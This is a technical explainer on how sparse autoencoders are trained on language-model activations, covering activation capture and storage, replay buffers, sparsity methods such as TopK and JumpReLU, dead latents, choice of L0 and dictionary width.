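Researchers capture activations with a hook, a small function that copies the vector at a chosen point in the forward pass. Lieberum and colleagues placed hooks at three sites in every layer: the combined output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream at the end of the layer. Covering the same sites in all 32 layers of Llama-3.1 8B would require 96 hooks, each copying a vector of 4,096 numbers.

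A few tokens, usually the special token that marks the start of a text, produce activation vectors far longer than the others, and training on squared error would give them far too much weight. Lieberum and colleagues discarded start, end and padding tokens. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, removed start tokens and any activation more than ten times a reference length. The length rule is safer because very long activations can also occur later in a text. In R1, Goodfire found them near the end of the stock phrase with which the model begins its reasoning, "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…", where a filter that removed only the first token would have missed them.

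Researchers then shuffle the activations, because neighbouring tokens come from the same document and have related activations. A batch of 4,096 activations taken in order might cover only four passages of about a thousand tokens each, and that training step would shift the dictionary towards their topics. Shuffling is easy when the data fit in memory, but Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* describes how it became "a major headache" once the company had 100 terabytes, or 100 billion activations of a kilobyte each. In Anthropic's first method, every machine read the entire dataset and wrote its own share of the shuffled result, which took hours and later days.

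The replacement works in passes. Each machine reads a different slice of the data, shuffles it in memory and spreads it over 100 files. The first files from all the machines will together form the first hundredth of the final order, the second files the second hundredth, and so on. This turns one huge shuffle into 100 smaller ones, and the machines repeat the procedure until each piece fits in memory. If a machine can hold 100 gigabytes, two passes are enough for 10 terabytes, three for a petabyte and four for 100 petabytes. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled only within groups of about a million activations, enough to mix roughly a thousand passages of a thousand tokens. They suspect that a perfect shuffle would have helped little, but did not check.

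Finally, the vectors should be put on a common scale. Typical lengths can differ by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites, and the reconstruction error grows with the square of the length. The same sparsity penalty would therefore be strong at one site and negligible at another. Lieberum and colleagues divided all activations from a site by one fixed number, chosen so that the average squared length was 1. After training, they built this factor into the SAE's weights, so users can feed in raw activations. Some researchers instead rescale every vector separately to length 1. This discards each activation's length, so anyone who puts the SAE's reconstruction back into the model has to restore the length first.

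### Storing or streaming

At 2 bytes per number, storage for Llama-3.1 8B adds up as follows.

| Tokens | Sites | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 1 | 328 gigabytes |
| 1.28 billion | 1 | 10.5 terabytes |
| 16 billion | 1 | 131 terabytes |
| 16 billion | 96 | 12.6 petabytes |

Lieberum and colleagues used 16 billion tokens for their widest dictionaries, which had about a million latents, and 4 to 8 billion for the others. They stored every number in 4 bytes instead of 2. Eight billion activations from one site of Gemma 2 9B took about 100 tebibytes, and the whole project saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) to disk. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports a total of about 110 petabytes for the successor suite, nearly five times as much. The newer suite covers every layer of five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions, while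 the first covered only three layers of its 27-billion-parameter model.

The alternative to storing activations is to stream them, as Ghosh and colleagues did. The language model runs during SAE training and fills a temporary buffer with activations. The SAE trains on batches from the buffer, and new activations replace the used ones. Streaming needs almost no disk space, but every new SAE requires another run of the language model. Lieberum and colleagues stored their activations because they wanted to try many sparsity settings and retrain at will. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at least ten times less than regenerating them once. They would have preferred streaming if they had known the right settings in advance, or if disk space or reading speed had been too limited.

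Disk reading speed can easily limit training, because an SAE is a shallow network that processes each batch quickly. Eight of Google's TPU chips took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 activations with a dictionary of 131,000 latents. At 4 bytes per number, such a batch from Gemma 2 9B takes up 59 megabytes, so the disks have to deliver about 1.3 gigabytes per second to keep a single training run supplied. Lieberum and colleagues trained several SAEs at once on activations from the same site in the model, using shared servers that read each batch from disk once and passed it to all of them.

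### Replaying a smaller buffer

These sums assume that training needs a new activation at every step. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) tested that assumption on the residual stream at layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B. It separated the number of activations processed during training, N, from the number of distinct activations, U. If U is smaller than N, training goes through the stored buffer N/U times.

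Their main experiment was a grid of 96 training runs combining three values of N (128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion), four dictionary sizes (16,000 to 128,000 latents) and eight buffer sizes, from a buffer as large as N down to one replayed 128 times. All the SAEs averaged 32 active latents per token. The researchers measured explained variance on a million tokens kept out of every buffer.

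Very small buffers did badly, however often training replayed them. With 16,000 latents and N at 128 million, explained variance was 0.580 for a buffer of 1 million activations and 0.639 with no replay at all. But the curves soon flattened. Koriagin and colleagues counted a buffer as sufficient if its result came within 0.005 of the best one for the same dictionary and budget. At N = 1.28 billion, they found:

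| Latents | Best explained variance | Saturation range | Storage at the lower end | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.653 | 20–40 million | 164 gigabytes | 64× |
| 32,000 | 0.681 | 40–80 million | 328 gigabytes | 32× |
| 64,000 | 0.703 | 80–160 million | 655 gigabytes | 16× |
| 128,000 | 0.720 | 160–320 million | 1.3 terabytes | 8× |

Each range runs from the smallest tested buffer that was sufficient to the next size tested. The buffer has to grow roughly in proportion to the dictionary, but hardly at all with N once N is large enough. For the three smaller dictionaries, the ranges were the same at 640 million as at 1.28 billion. Across the grid, storage fell by a factor of 8 to 64.

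To describe the trade-off, the researchers adapted a formula that others had developed for training language models on repeated text. Let R = N/U − 1 be the number of repetitions after the first pass. The buffer is then worth

N_eff = U · (1 + R₀ · (1 − e^(−R/R₀)))

fresh activations. The constant R₀ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. While R is much smaller than R₀, a repeated activation is worth nearly as much as a new one. When R is much larger, N_eff levels off at U · (1 + R₀), and further passes add almost nothing. The fit improved when R₀ was allowed to shrink as the dictionary grew, so that R₀ = 103.3 · D^(−0.526), where D is the number of latents in thousands. Doubling the dictionary multiplies R₀ by about 0.69. With N_eff in millions, the full law is

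explained variance = 0.760 − 0.328 · D^(−0.486) − 0.440 · N_eff^(−0.477)

The second term is the loss from having too few latents and the third the loss from having too little data.

For 32,000 latents, R₀ is about 17. A buffer of 40 million activations replayed until N reaches 1.28 billion has R = 31 and is equivalent to about 600 million fresh activations. With the same N, a buffer of 10 million is equivalent to only about 177 million. The law predicts an explained variance of 0.678 for the 40-million buffer and 0.685 without replay. This gap of 0.007 is slightly above the 0.005 tolerance, but the buffer passed in the actual runs. In six of the twelve combinations of dictionary and budget, the law gives a buffer one step larger than the measurements do, and in the other six it gives the same size. Its typical error over the grid is 0.0048, almost as large as the tolerance, so a short pilot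 run is a better guide than the formula when disk space is tight.

Koriagin and colleagues also saw the flattening at an early and a late layer of Llama, in three Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, and with two other SAE designs. It persisted when they replaced web text with mathematics or Python code, but the buffer size they needed varied. Mathematical text required 80 million activations and Python required 40 million, and halving the tolerance doubled the required buffer in several cases. They ran each configuration only once, so the results have no error bars, and they kept sparsity fixed in the main grid of experiments.

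A smaller buffer also saves computation, though less than it saves disk space, because the SAE still has to process all N activations. By a rough count, running half of Llama takes about four times as many arithmetic operations per token as training a dictionary of 32,768 latents. Replaying a buffer 32 times would cut the total work by a factor of nearly five. Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running time.

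### Rare features and small buffers

Replaying a buffer cannot help an SAE learn a feature that is missing from it. If a feature occurs independently on each token with probability p, the chance that a buffer of U activations contains no example is (1 − p)^U. For a feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens and a buffer of 40 million, this is about 0.67. The risk is higher in real text because rare subjects come in clusters. If the feature appears ten times in each document that mentions it, and the buffer consists of whole documents, the chance of missing it rises to about 0.96.

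Missing the feature entirely would barely change the average explained variance. If the feature accounts for a tenth of the variance on the tokens where it occurs, missing it would lower the average by about one part in a billion, far below the tolerance of 0.005. The million-token test set would probably not reveal the omission either, because it has a 99% chance of containing no example of the feature.

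Without replay, the same feature would appear about 13 times in 1.28 billion tokens, which may also be too few for a latent to form. A feature ten times as common is a more practical worry. A 40-million-token buffer would contain about four examples of it, each repeated 32 times, while fresh data would contain about 128 different ones. An SAE might fit those four passages well without learning what they have in common. An auditor may be looking specifically for rare features, and the best remedy is probably to deliberately add text that contains them.

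Koriagin and colleagues also scored how well a language model could describe their SAEs' latents. The scores came close to their best with a buffer of 40 million activations for the smallest dictionary and 160 million for the next two. These buffers were two to four times the size suggested based on explained variance, though the differences in score were small. But feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one fires instead, got somewhat worse with larger buffers for two of the three dictionaries tested.

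Ghosh and colleagues provide stronger evidence that dictionaries can differ even when their reconstruction is similar. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations, without replay, and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction came close to the 500-million reference early on, but many latents still differed. They paired each latent with its closest counterpart and counted a match only if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, matches rose from 2% at 5 million activations to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For a standard ReLU SAE, they rose from 28% to 47%. More data might not bring these figures to 100%, because SAEs trained on identical data from different random starting points also learn partly different latents. Still, the steady rise suggests that more data was changing the dictionary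 after reconstruction had almost stopped improving.

Ghosh and colleagues tried to select varied activations by repeatedly picking the one farthest from those already selected. This favoured unusually long vectors. When they selected 5 million activations from Gemma 2 2B, the average length was 29% above normal. Sparse autoencoders trained on these selections usually had latents that were easier for a language model to describe, but their reconstruction was worse than with a random sample.

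### Running the largest models

One graphics card can collect activations from a model the size of Llama-3.1 8B. DeepSeek R1 is too large for that, and Goodfire had to build its own inference engine to run the model at scale. Few independent researchers could do the same, so along with the SAEs, Goodfire published a database of the passages that most strongly activate each latent.

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, published in February 2026, describes harvesting 3 billion activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open reasoning model with a trillion parameters. At 100 tokens per second, which Goodfire gives as an example of naive throughput, this would have taken nearly a year. Programs called inference servers run large models much faster, but they do so by rearranging the work, which makes it hard to match activations to tokens. They join tokens from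 unrelated requests into one long list, cut long documents into chunks that they process separately, and split the model's calculations across several graphics processors (GPUs).

Goodfire modified an open-source server called SGLang and avoided some of these problems by choosing carefully what to capture. It prepared the transcripts beforehand and only ran the model over them. This is faster than generating text because a model can process many tokens of an existing transcript at once, but must generate new tokens one at a time. Goodfire also captured the residual stream at the point in a layer where the eight GPUs had just combined their partial results, so each GPU already held the complete vector.

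The remaining problem was to get the vectors off the GPUs without stalling the model. The server first copies each vector to a reserved area of GPU memory, which is fast, and continues with the forward pass. A separate process moves the copies to the computer's main memory. Another process sorts them back into documents, labels each with its position in the text, compresses them and writes them to disk. Without the labels, nobody could later look up the passages on which a latent fires.

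Each machine had eight GPUs and processed 14,000 tokens per second. Ten of them finished in about six hours, or 480 GPU-hours. Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken close to a week. The compressed activations filled about 33 terabytes, or about 11,000 bytes per activation. Kimi K2's residual stream is 7,168 numbers wide, so each activation would take 14,336 bytes uncompressed. Compression therefore saved about a quarter of the space.

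Goodfire says tens of millions of tokens can be enough for a small model, but a model as large as Kimi K2 needs billions because it encodes more concepts and finer distinctions. The Llama results suggest that the number of tokens needed depends mainly on the size of the dictionary. If they carried over to Kimi K2, Goodfire's ten machines could collect the 40 million activations for a dictionary of 32,000 latents in less than five minutes. But Koriagin and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters, and a researcher who wants to capture finer distinctions would also want a larger dictionary, which requires a larger buffer.

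Other researchers no longer have to build all of this themselves. *vLLM-Lens* describes a free add-on, hosted in a UK government code repository, for vLLM, another popular inference server. On a model with 30 billion parameters, capturing activations from one layer slowed the server by only about 20%. The add-on was 8 times faster than the standard Hugging Face library and 45 times faster than TransformerLens, a common research tool, although its developers ran the comparison on the cluster they had tuned it for. They also used it on Kimi K2.5, another trillion-parameter model, with 16 GPUs. At its release, the add-on could read only the residual stream, so anyone who wanted attention or MLP outputs had to add the hooks.

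## Training the autoencoder: how sparsity is enforced and what goes wrong

The hard part of training an SAE is keeping most latents inactive on any given input without distorting the activations of the rest. Most SAE designs since 2023 began as fixes for a flaw in an earlier method of enforcing sparsity.

### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

Researchers want to limit L0, the number of active latents per token, but this count changes in jumps and so gives training no useful gradient. The original loss instead penalises the L1 norm, the summed strength of the active latents, which falls smoothly as a latent weakens. This penalty lets training push unneeded latents to zero, but it also weakens the useful ones.

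Take a single latent whose direction has length 1, and a feature present at strength a. If the latent reads f, the loss is

(a − f)² + λf

Its derivative, −2(a − f) + λ, is zero at f = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a true strength of a = 2 is read as f = 1.8. The shortfall is 0.2 for any feature stronger than 0.2, so a feature at 0.5 loses 40% of its strength, and one at 0.2 or below is read as zero. This bias is called shrinkage. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) found in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that scaling the readings back up afterwards does not fully correct the problem, because the penalty also makes the SAE learn worse directions.

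The ReLU causes a related problem. The encoder's raw output for a latent, its pre-activation, is often slightly positive when the feature is absent. A negative offset in b_enc keeps the latent at zero in these cases, but it also lowers the latent's activation by the same amount whenever the feature is present.

### Gated SAEs

Rajamanoharan and colleagues traced shrinkage to the encoder's two jobs, detecting which features are present and estimating their strength. Only detection needs a sparsity penalty. Their gated SAE therefore computes the two separately:

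f(x) = 1[W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate > 0] ⊙ ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

The first factor is a gate, 1 or 0 for each latent, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. To keep the SAE small, each latent uses the same direction in both matrices, up to a scale factor. The penalty applies only to the gate. A gate that jumps from 0 to 1 passes on no gradient, so the loss penalises the positive part of the gate's input. A further term penalises the error when the activation is reconstructed from those positive parts, so that gates open for latents that improve the reconstruction.

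The extra term increases the compute needed for a training step by up to 50%. Gated SAEs were therefore compared with L1 SAEs that had 50% more latents. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, the gated SAEs typically needed half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction.

### TopK and BatchTopK

A gated SAE still has a λ, and the only way to find the value that produces a desired L0 is to try several. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, dropped the penalty altogether. Their encoder is

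f(x) = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec))

where TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. The loss is just the reconstruction error, so nothing shrinks, and L0 equals k by construction. With 32,768 latents, TopK gave better reconstructions than a ReLU with an L1 penalty at the same sparsity and roughly matched gated SAEs. Its lead over ReLU grew with the size of the dictionary.

TopK uses k latents for every token, regardless of how much information the activation contains. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to the whole batch instead, keeping the n × k largest pre-activations across n tokens. The resulting SAEs used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. The start-of-text token, which carries little information, was among those that used few.

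During training, whether a latent fires on one token now depends on the other tokens in the batch. That would be unacceptable in use, because the same sentence could give different results depending on what else was in the batch. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the rule with a fixed threshold, which they calculate by taking the smallest surviving activation in each batch and averaging over many batches. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes the same switch.

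### JumpReLU

BatchTopK ends up with one threshold for the whole dictionary, although some latents have noisier pre-activations than others. JumpReLU SAEs, which appeared five months before BatchTopK, learn a separate threshold θ for each latent:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train them on the quantity that L1 only approximates:

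‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The last term counts active latents and ignores their strength, so it causes no shrinkage. But for any one token, a tiny change in a threshold almost never changes which latents fire, so the ordinary gradient for the threshold is zero. The researchers' solution rests on the average over many tokens, which does change smoothly, because some pre-activations always lie close to the threshold. They derive

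∂E[loss]/∂θᵢ = (E[2θᵢ dᵢ · (x − x̂) | zᵢ = θᵢ] − λ) · pᵢ(θᵢ)

where zᵢ is the pre-activation of latent i and pᵢ(θᵢ) is how densely its pre-activations cluster at the threshold. The first term in the bracket is the reconstruction lost when borderline activations are cut, and λ is the saving. Training raises the threshold while the saving is larger and stops when the two are equal.

Training estimates this gradient from the few pre-activations that fall inside a narrow window around the threshold. The method, called a straight-through estimator, computes the SAE's output with the true jump but updates the weights with a substitute gradient. The estimates are noisy if the window is too narrow and biased if it is too wide. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that a width of 0.001 worked across models and sites once the activations were on a common scale.

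The following example shows four latents on two tokens. The JumpReLU thresholds are 0.5, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5.

| Rule | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activations | 2.1, 0.9, 0.6, −0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, −0.5 |
| ReLU | 2.1, 0.9, 0.6, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 2.1, 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 2.1, 0.9, 0.6, 0 | 0.4, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU | 2.1, 0, 0.6, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

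TopK has to keep two weak values on the second token, while BatchTopK gives one of those places to the first token. JumpReLU keeps the 0.6 but drops the second latent's 0.9, because that latent has a higher threshold. It also leaves the second token with no active latents.

On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK, and five human raters judged latents from gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs about equally interpretable. In Bussmann and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU. But when they ran the model on the reconstructions, BatchTopK degraded its predictions less than JumpReLU only at the sparsest setting, k = 16. The two methods are close enough that, for most purposes, users can choose whichever is more convenient. BatchTopK had the advantage there because the user sets L0 directly, but JumpReLU users can now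 do nearly the same. McDougall and colleagues replaced JumpReLU's penalty on the number of active latents with one on the squared distance between L0 and a chosen target.

### Matryoshka training

All these rules limit how many latents fire, and a large dictionary can meet the limit in unhelpful ways. It might merge "red" and "triangle" into a single latent for red triangles, which saves one activation whenever both occur. Feature absorption also saves activations, since a specific latent fires in place of a general one. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, address this by training several dictionaries nested inside one another, like Russian dolls. The loss is

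Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + α · L_aux

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone, the sum runs over a list of sizes, and L_aux is a term against dead latents.

Suppose the nested dictionaries have 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents, latent 500 responds to female names and latent 20,000 responds to the name "Lily". In an ordinary SAE, latent 500 could stop firing on "Lily" without increasing the reconstruction error, because latent 20,000 can represent both "female name" and "Lily". In the nested SAE, this would increase the error of the two smaller reconstructions, which do not include latent 20,000. Training on all three reconstructions therefore keeps general concepts in the early latents and allows the later ones to represent more specific concepts.

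Nesting can be combined with any sparsity rule, and Bussmann and colleagues used it with BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B. Absorption fell, and the latents were better at detecting labelled concepts and removing chosen concepts, but reconstruction was slightly worse.

Nobody knows a real model's true features, so it is hard to tell which SAE design recovers them best. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with realistic correlations and hierarchies, and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on them. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best despite poor reconstruction, and JumpReLU and BatchTopK were nearly equal. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over, reconstructed the activations best but matched the true features poorly. As the features overlapped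 more, these SAEs' reconstruction improved while their match got worse. This supports the early decision by Bricken and colleagues to use a simple encoder.

Even the best SAE detected features less accurately than classifiers trained on labels for the 4,096 most frequent features. Its latents reached an average F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, of about 0.88, against 0.97 for the classifiers. The features in this test were linear directions by construction, so a failure of the linear representation hypothesis can't explain the gap. The SAEs were deliberately given fewer latents than there were features, as is probably the case for real models, and that may explain some of it. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting also doesn't guarantee the same useful latents in another training run or at another sparsity level.

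### Dead latents

A latent that never fires contributes nothing to the reconstruction and receives no gradient from it, so it usually stays inactive. In 2024 such latents were the main source of waste in large dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire over a sample of 10 million tokens. By that measure, about 2% of the latents were dead in their 1-million-latent dictionary, 35% in the 4-million one and 65% in the 34-million one.

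Some of these latents may have been rarely active rather than dead. A latent for a feature that occurs independently once in 100 million tokens would have a 90% chance of not activating in such a sample. But with 300 active latents per token, the sample would contain 3 billion activations, an average of about 90 per latent in the largest dictionary.

Gao and colleagues used the same definition for a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4 and found only 7% dead. That left about 15 million working latents, more than the roughly 12 million in Anthropic's dictionary, which was twice as large. The two projects differed in model, sparsity rule and training data, so the remedies may not explain the whole difference. Gao and colleagues' own experiments are better evidence of the remedies' effect, because up to 90% of latents died when no remedy was used.

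Of the two remedies used, the one that takes less compute is to initialise the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. Each latent then initially responds to the direction it adds to the reconstruction, so its firing tends to be useful from the first training step. The two matrices can diverge as training continues.

The other is an auxiliary loss. Let e = x − x̂ be the error that the active latents leave. The SAE computes an estimate ê of this error using only the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, usually 512. Training adds ‖e − ê‖² to the loss with a small weight, usually 1/32, which gives dead latents a gradient towards reconstructing what the active latents miss. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports 286 dead latents without this loss and none with it, at almost the same reconstruction quality.

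An older remedy, resampling, periodically resets dead latents. The version used for *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds the worst-reconstructed activation in the current batch and points a dead latent towards the remaining error. It skips this step when more than 80% of latents are dead. Resampling has become less necessary. Gated SAEs needed it with the original L1 penalty but not with one weighted by ‖dᵢ‖, and JumpReLU SAEs had few dead latents without it.

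Dead latents have reappeared in some newer designs. In *SynthSAEBench*, they were apparently why Matryoshka SAEs did worse at low L0. Adding a separate auxiliary loss for each nested dictionary reduced the number of dead latents but did not eliminate them.

### Choosing L0

For years, researchers treated the choice of L0 as a matter of preference. Lowering it left fewer active features to read but made the reconstruction worse, and papers compared designs by plotting reconstruction quality against L0. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that some L0 values are wrong and that most public SAEs use a wrong value.

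If two features often occur together and the SAE has room for only one latent, a latent pointing between them captures some of both, while one aligned with either feature misses the other entirely. Mixing the features therefore lowers the squared error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed this with five artificial features, two of which were present on average. They started an SAE from the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. One feature was correlated with the other four, and training added some of that feature to each of the other four latents. When the correlation was negative, training subtracted some of it instead. The researchers give the example of a language model in which a latent for French poetry might contain some "minus Harry Potter".

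They then built a larger model with 50 features, 11 of them present on average, and trained an SAE on it with L0 set to 5. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, restricted to the same L0, had 4.88. Choosing between the two by reconstruction error would therefore mean discarding the correct one. This weakens much of the evidence for the designs above, because most of the early comparisons judged them by reconstruction error in the same way.

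An L0 that is too high also mixes features, but it does less damage. In the toy model, many latents stayed correct when L0 was 18, whereas all of them were affected when it was 5. The direction in which L0 changes during training also matters. SAEs that started at an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 learned the correct features, while those that started at 2 and went up never fully recovered.

Real models have no known L0 to aim for, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure: the average absolute cosine between all pairs of directions in the dictionary,

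c_dec = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all i < j

Latents that contain pieces of the same features point in more similar directions, which raises c_dec. In the toy model, c_dec was lowest when L0 was at its true value of 11. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Across more than 100 labelled tasks, classifiers that used a handful of latents also did best at an L0 of around 200.

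The measure needs no labels, but it doesn't always identify the best L0. On one layer of Gemma, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range above 200, so the measure could only rule out values that were too low. There may be no single best value, since at an L0 of 750 some latents on another layer seemed to fire too often and others too rarely. JumpReLU performed better than BatchTopK at such high settings, probably because it can adjust each latent's threshold separately.

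How much a higher L0 hurts depends on what the latents are for. In *SynthSAEBench*, it made latents miss fewer occurrences of their feature but produce more false positives. Gao and colleagues found that it made latents harder to describe as simple patterns of tokens, though better at detecting known concepts. McDougall and colleagues saw no significant loss of interpretability on Gemma 3 1B, but they only tested L0 targets from 10 to 150. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that L0 values below 100 are very common among the SAEs on Neuronpedia, even for large models. Anyone using such an SAE should suspect that its latents mix correlated concepts, particularly before steering with them.

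### Latents that fire too often

Some latents fire on a large share of all tokens, and these dense latents tend to be harder to interpret. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs produce more of them than gated SAEs do. In the JumpReLU experiments on Gemma 2 9B, fewer than 0.06% of 131,000 latents fired on more than a tenth of tokens. That could be up to 79 latents, which would make up at least 8 of the active latents on an average token.

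McDougall and colleagues removed these latents by adding a penalty on high firing frequencies. A latent's frequency is the share of tokens in a batch on which it fires. This is an average of the same on-off steps that L0 counts, so the straight-through trick gives it a gradient too. With an aggressive setting, the penalty eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

Penalizing latents that fire often may remove real signals. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun and Stolfo, 2025) found that many dense latents track things a model needs almost constantly, such as the position in the text, the part of speech or how uncertain the next token is. These latents often come in pairs with opposite directions, which makes sense for a quantity that can be positive or negative, since a latent's activation can't go below zero. When new SAEs were trained on activations with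 these directions removed, few new dense latents appeared, which suggests that the signals were already in the residual stream. A frequency penalty gives a tidier dictionary for browsing named concepts, but someone studying how the model computes its output may be better off without it, because the penalty forces the SAE to express these signals some other way or leave them in its error.

### Fine-tuning through the language model

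Squared error weights all parts of an activation equally, but some small components may strongly affect the later layers while some large ones have little or no effect on them. End-to-end training accounts for this by also penalising changes in the model's predictions. Using it throughout training roughly quadruples the computation. It also rules out shuffling activations and prevents several SAEs from sharing one stored dataset.

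Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, showed that a short dose at the end is usually enough. The SAE trains on squared error as usual, then switches for the last 25 million tokens to

½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α · KL)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's predictions with the reconstruction differ from its original ones. The factor α is the ratio between this divergence and the squared error, recomputed for every batch. Without α, one term would dominate the other, because their sizes differed by a factor of 50 to 1,000. The squared error also matters because without it an SAE could preserve the predictions while producing activations unlike the model's own.

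On Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, this fine-tuning closed 20 to 50% of the gap in prediction error between the original model and the model running on reconstructions. It generally matched full end-to-end training in about half the time, but did worse at the sparsest setting, with 20 active latents. Adjusting the SAE in only two dimensions achieved more than half of the improvement, so much of the error seems to have a simple common source. The latents did not reliably improve along with the predictions. In ReLU SAEs, fine-tuning improved the detection of labelled concepts but made it harder to remove a misleading correlation from a classifier by switching latents off. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned only a few selected SAEs this way.

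### Settings to start from

For a dictionary of 32,768 latents on the residual stream of Llama-3.1 8B, the following are reasonable starting values.

| Setting | Starting value |
|---|---|
| Sparsity rule | BatchTopK, or JumpReLU with a target L0, with nested dictionaries |
| L0 | separate runs at 50, 100, 200 and 400, each lowered from a higher value early in training |
| Initial weights | encoder as the transpose of the decoder, directions of length 1 |
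| Dead latents | auxiliary loss on 512 dead latents, weight 1/32 |
| Batch size | 4,096 activations |
| Learning rate | 0.00007 to 0.0003, warmed up over 1,000 steps |
| Fine-tuning | last 25 million tokens, learning rate 0.00005 falling to zero |

The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, varies between recipes. McDougall and colleagues used 0.00007 for every dictionary. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 0.0002 with batches of 20,480 for the small Qwen3 chat models, and the BatchTopK experiments used 0.0003. Gao and colleagues found that the highest workable rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of latents, so a dictionary four times as wide needs about half the rate. With JumpReLU, both recent recipes also phase in the sparsity penalty, over about 41 million activations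 for Qwen3 and 205 million for Gemma 3. This probably has a similar benefit to starting with a high L0 and lowering it.

The evidence is strongest for the measures against dead latents, which helped in several projects and added little overhead. The evidence for nested dictionaries is good but comes from Gemma 2 2B, smaller models and artificial data. Fine-tuning is worth adding only if the SAE's output will replace the real activation, as when tracing how latents affect an answer.

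L0, the average number of latents active per token, is the least settled setting. He et al. chose targets of 80 and 160, below the 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests support. Those tests used models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1 8B has a residual stream twice as wide as Llama-3.2 1B's, so using 200 for the 8B model is an extrapolation. A higher L0 may also require more data. Koriagin et al. found small replay buffers sufficient for Llama-3.1 8B, but their SAEs had only 32 active latents per token.

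## Choosing the size of the dictionary: rare concepts and the cost of finding them

A dictionary of 32,768 latents can give separate latents to at most 32,768 concepts, and Llama-3.1 8B probably represents many more. Shi and colleagues point out that the researcher chooses the width of a dictionary, which is separate from the unknown number of features in the model. A dictionary that is too narrow leaves out the rare concepts first. The resources needed to include them rise so steeply that width is the main limit on how completely an SAE can describe a large model.

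### The London boroughs

Templeton and colleagues tested coverage by searching their dictionaries for particular concepts. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt ending in the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude wrote a description of each latent, and a person judged whether the description singled out the concept. For Feynman, "mid-20th century physicists" would fail, but adding "especially Richard Feynman" would be just enough to pass.

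Claude 3 Sonnet could list all 32 London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary, which had 34 million latents. The true share may be somewhat higher, since the test misses a latent that ranks sixth or has a vague description. But they found more concepts in the larger dictionaries than in the smaller ones, so dictionary size was at least part of the problem.

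### The frequency threshold

Whether a concept gets its own latent depends largely on how often it occurs. Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with unambiguous one-word names so they could estimate each concept's frequency by counting its name in text similar to the SAEs' training data. A few errors remained, for example because a count for the element lead includes the verb.

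They then looked for the frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent. In all three dictionaries, this frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents.

| Latents | Live latents | One divided by live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 1 million | once in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | about 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | about 12 million | once in 12 million tokens |

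The threshold was similar in all four categories. A concept's chance of having a latent rises gradually with its frequency, so the threshold is not a sharp cut-off. When the researchers multiplied each frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

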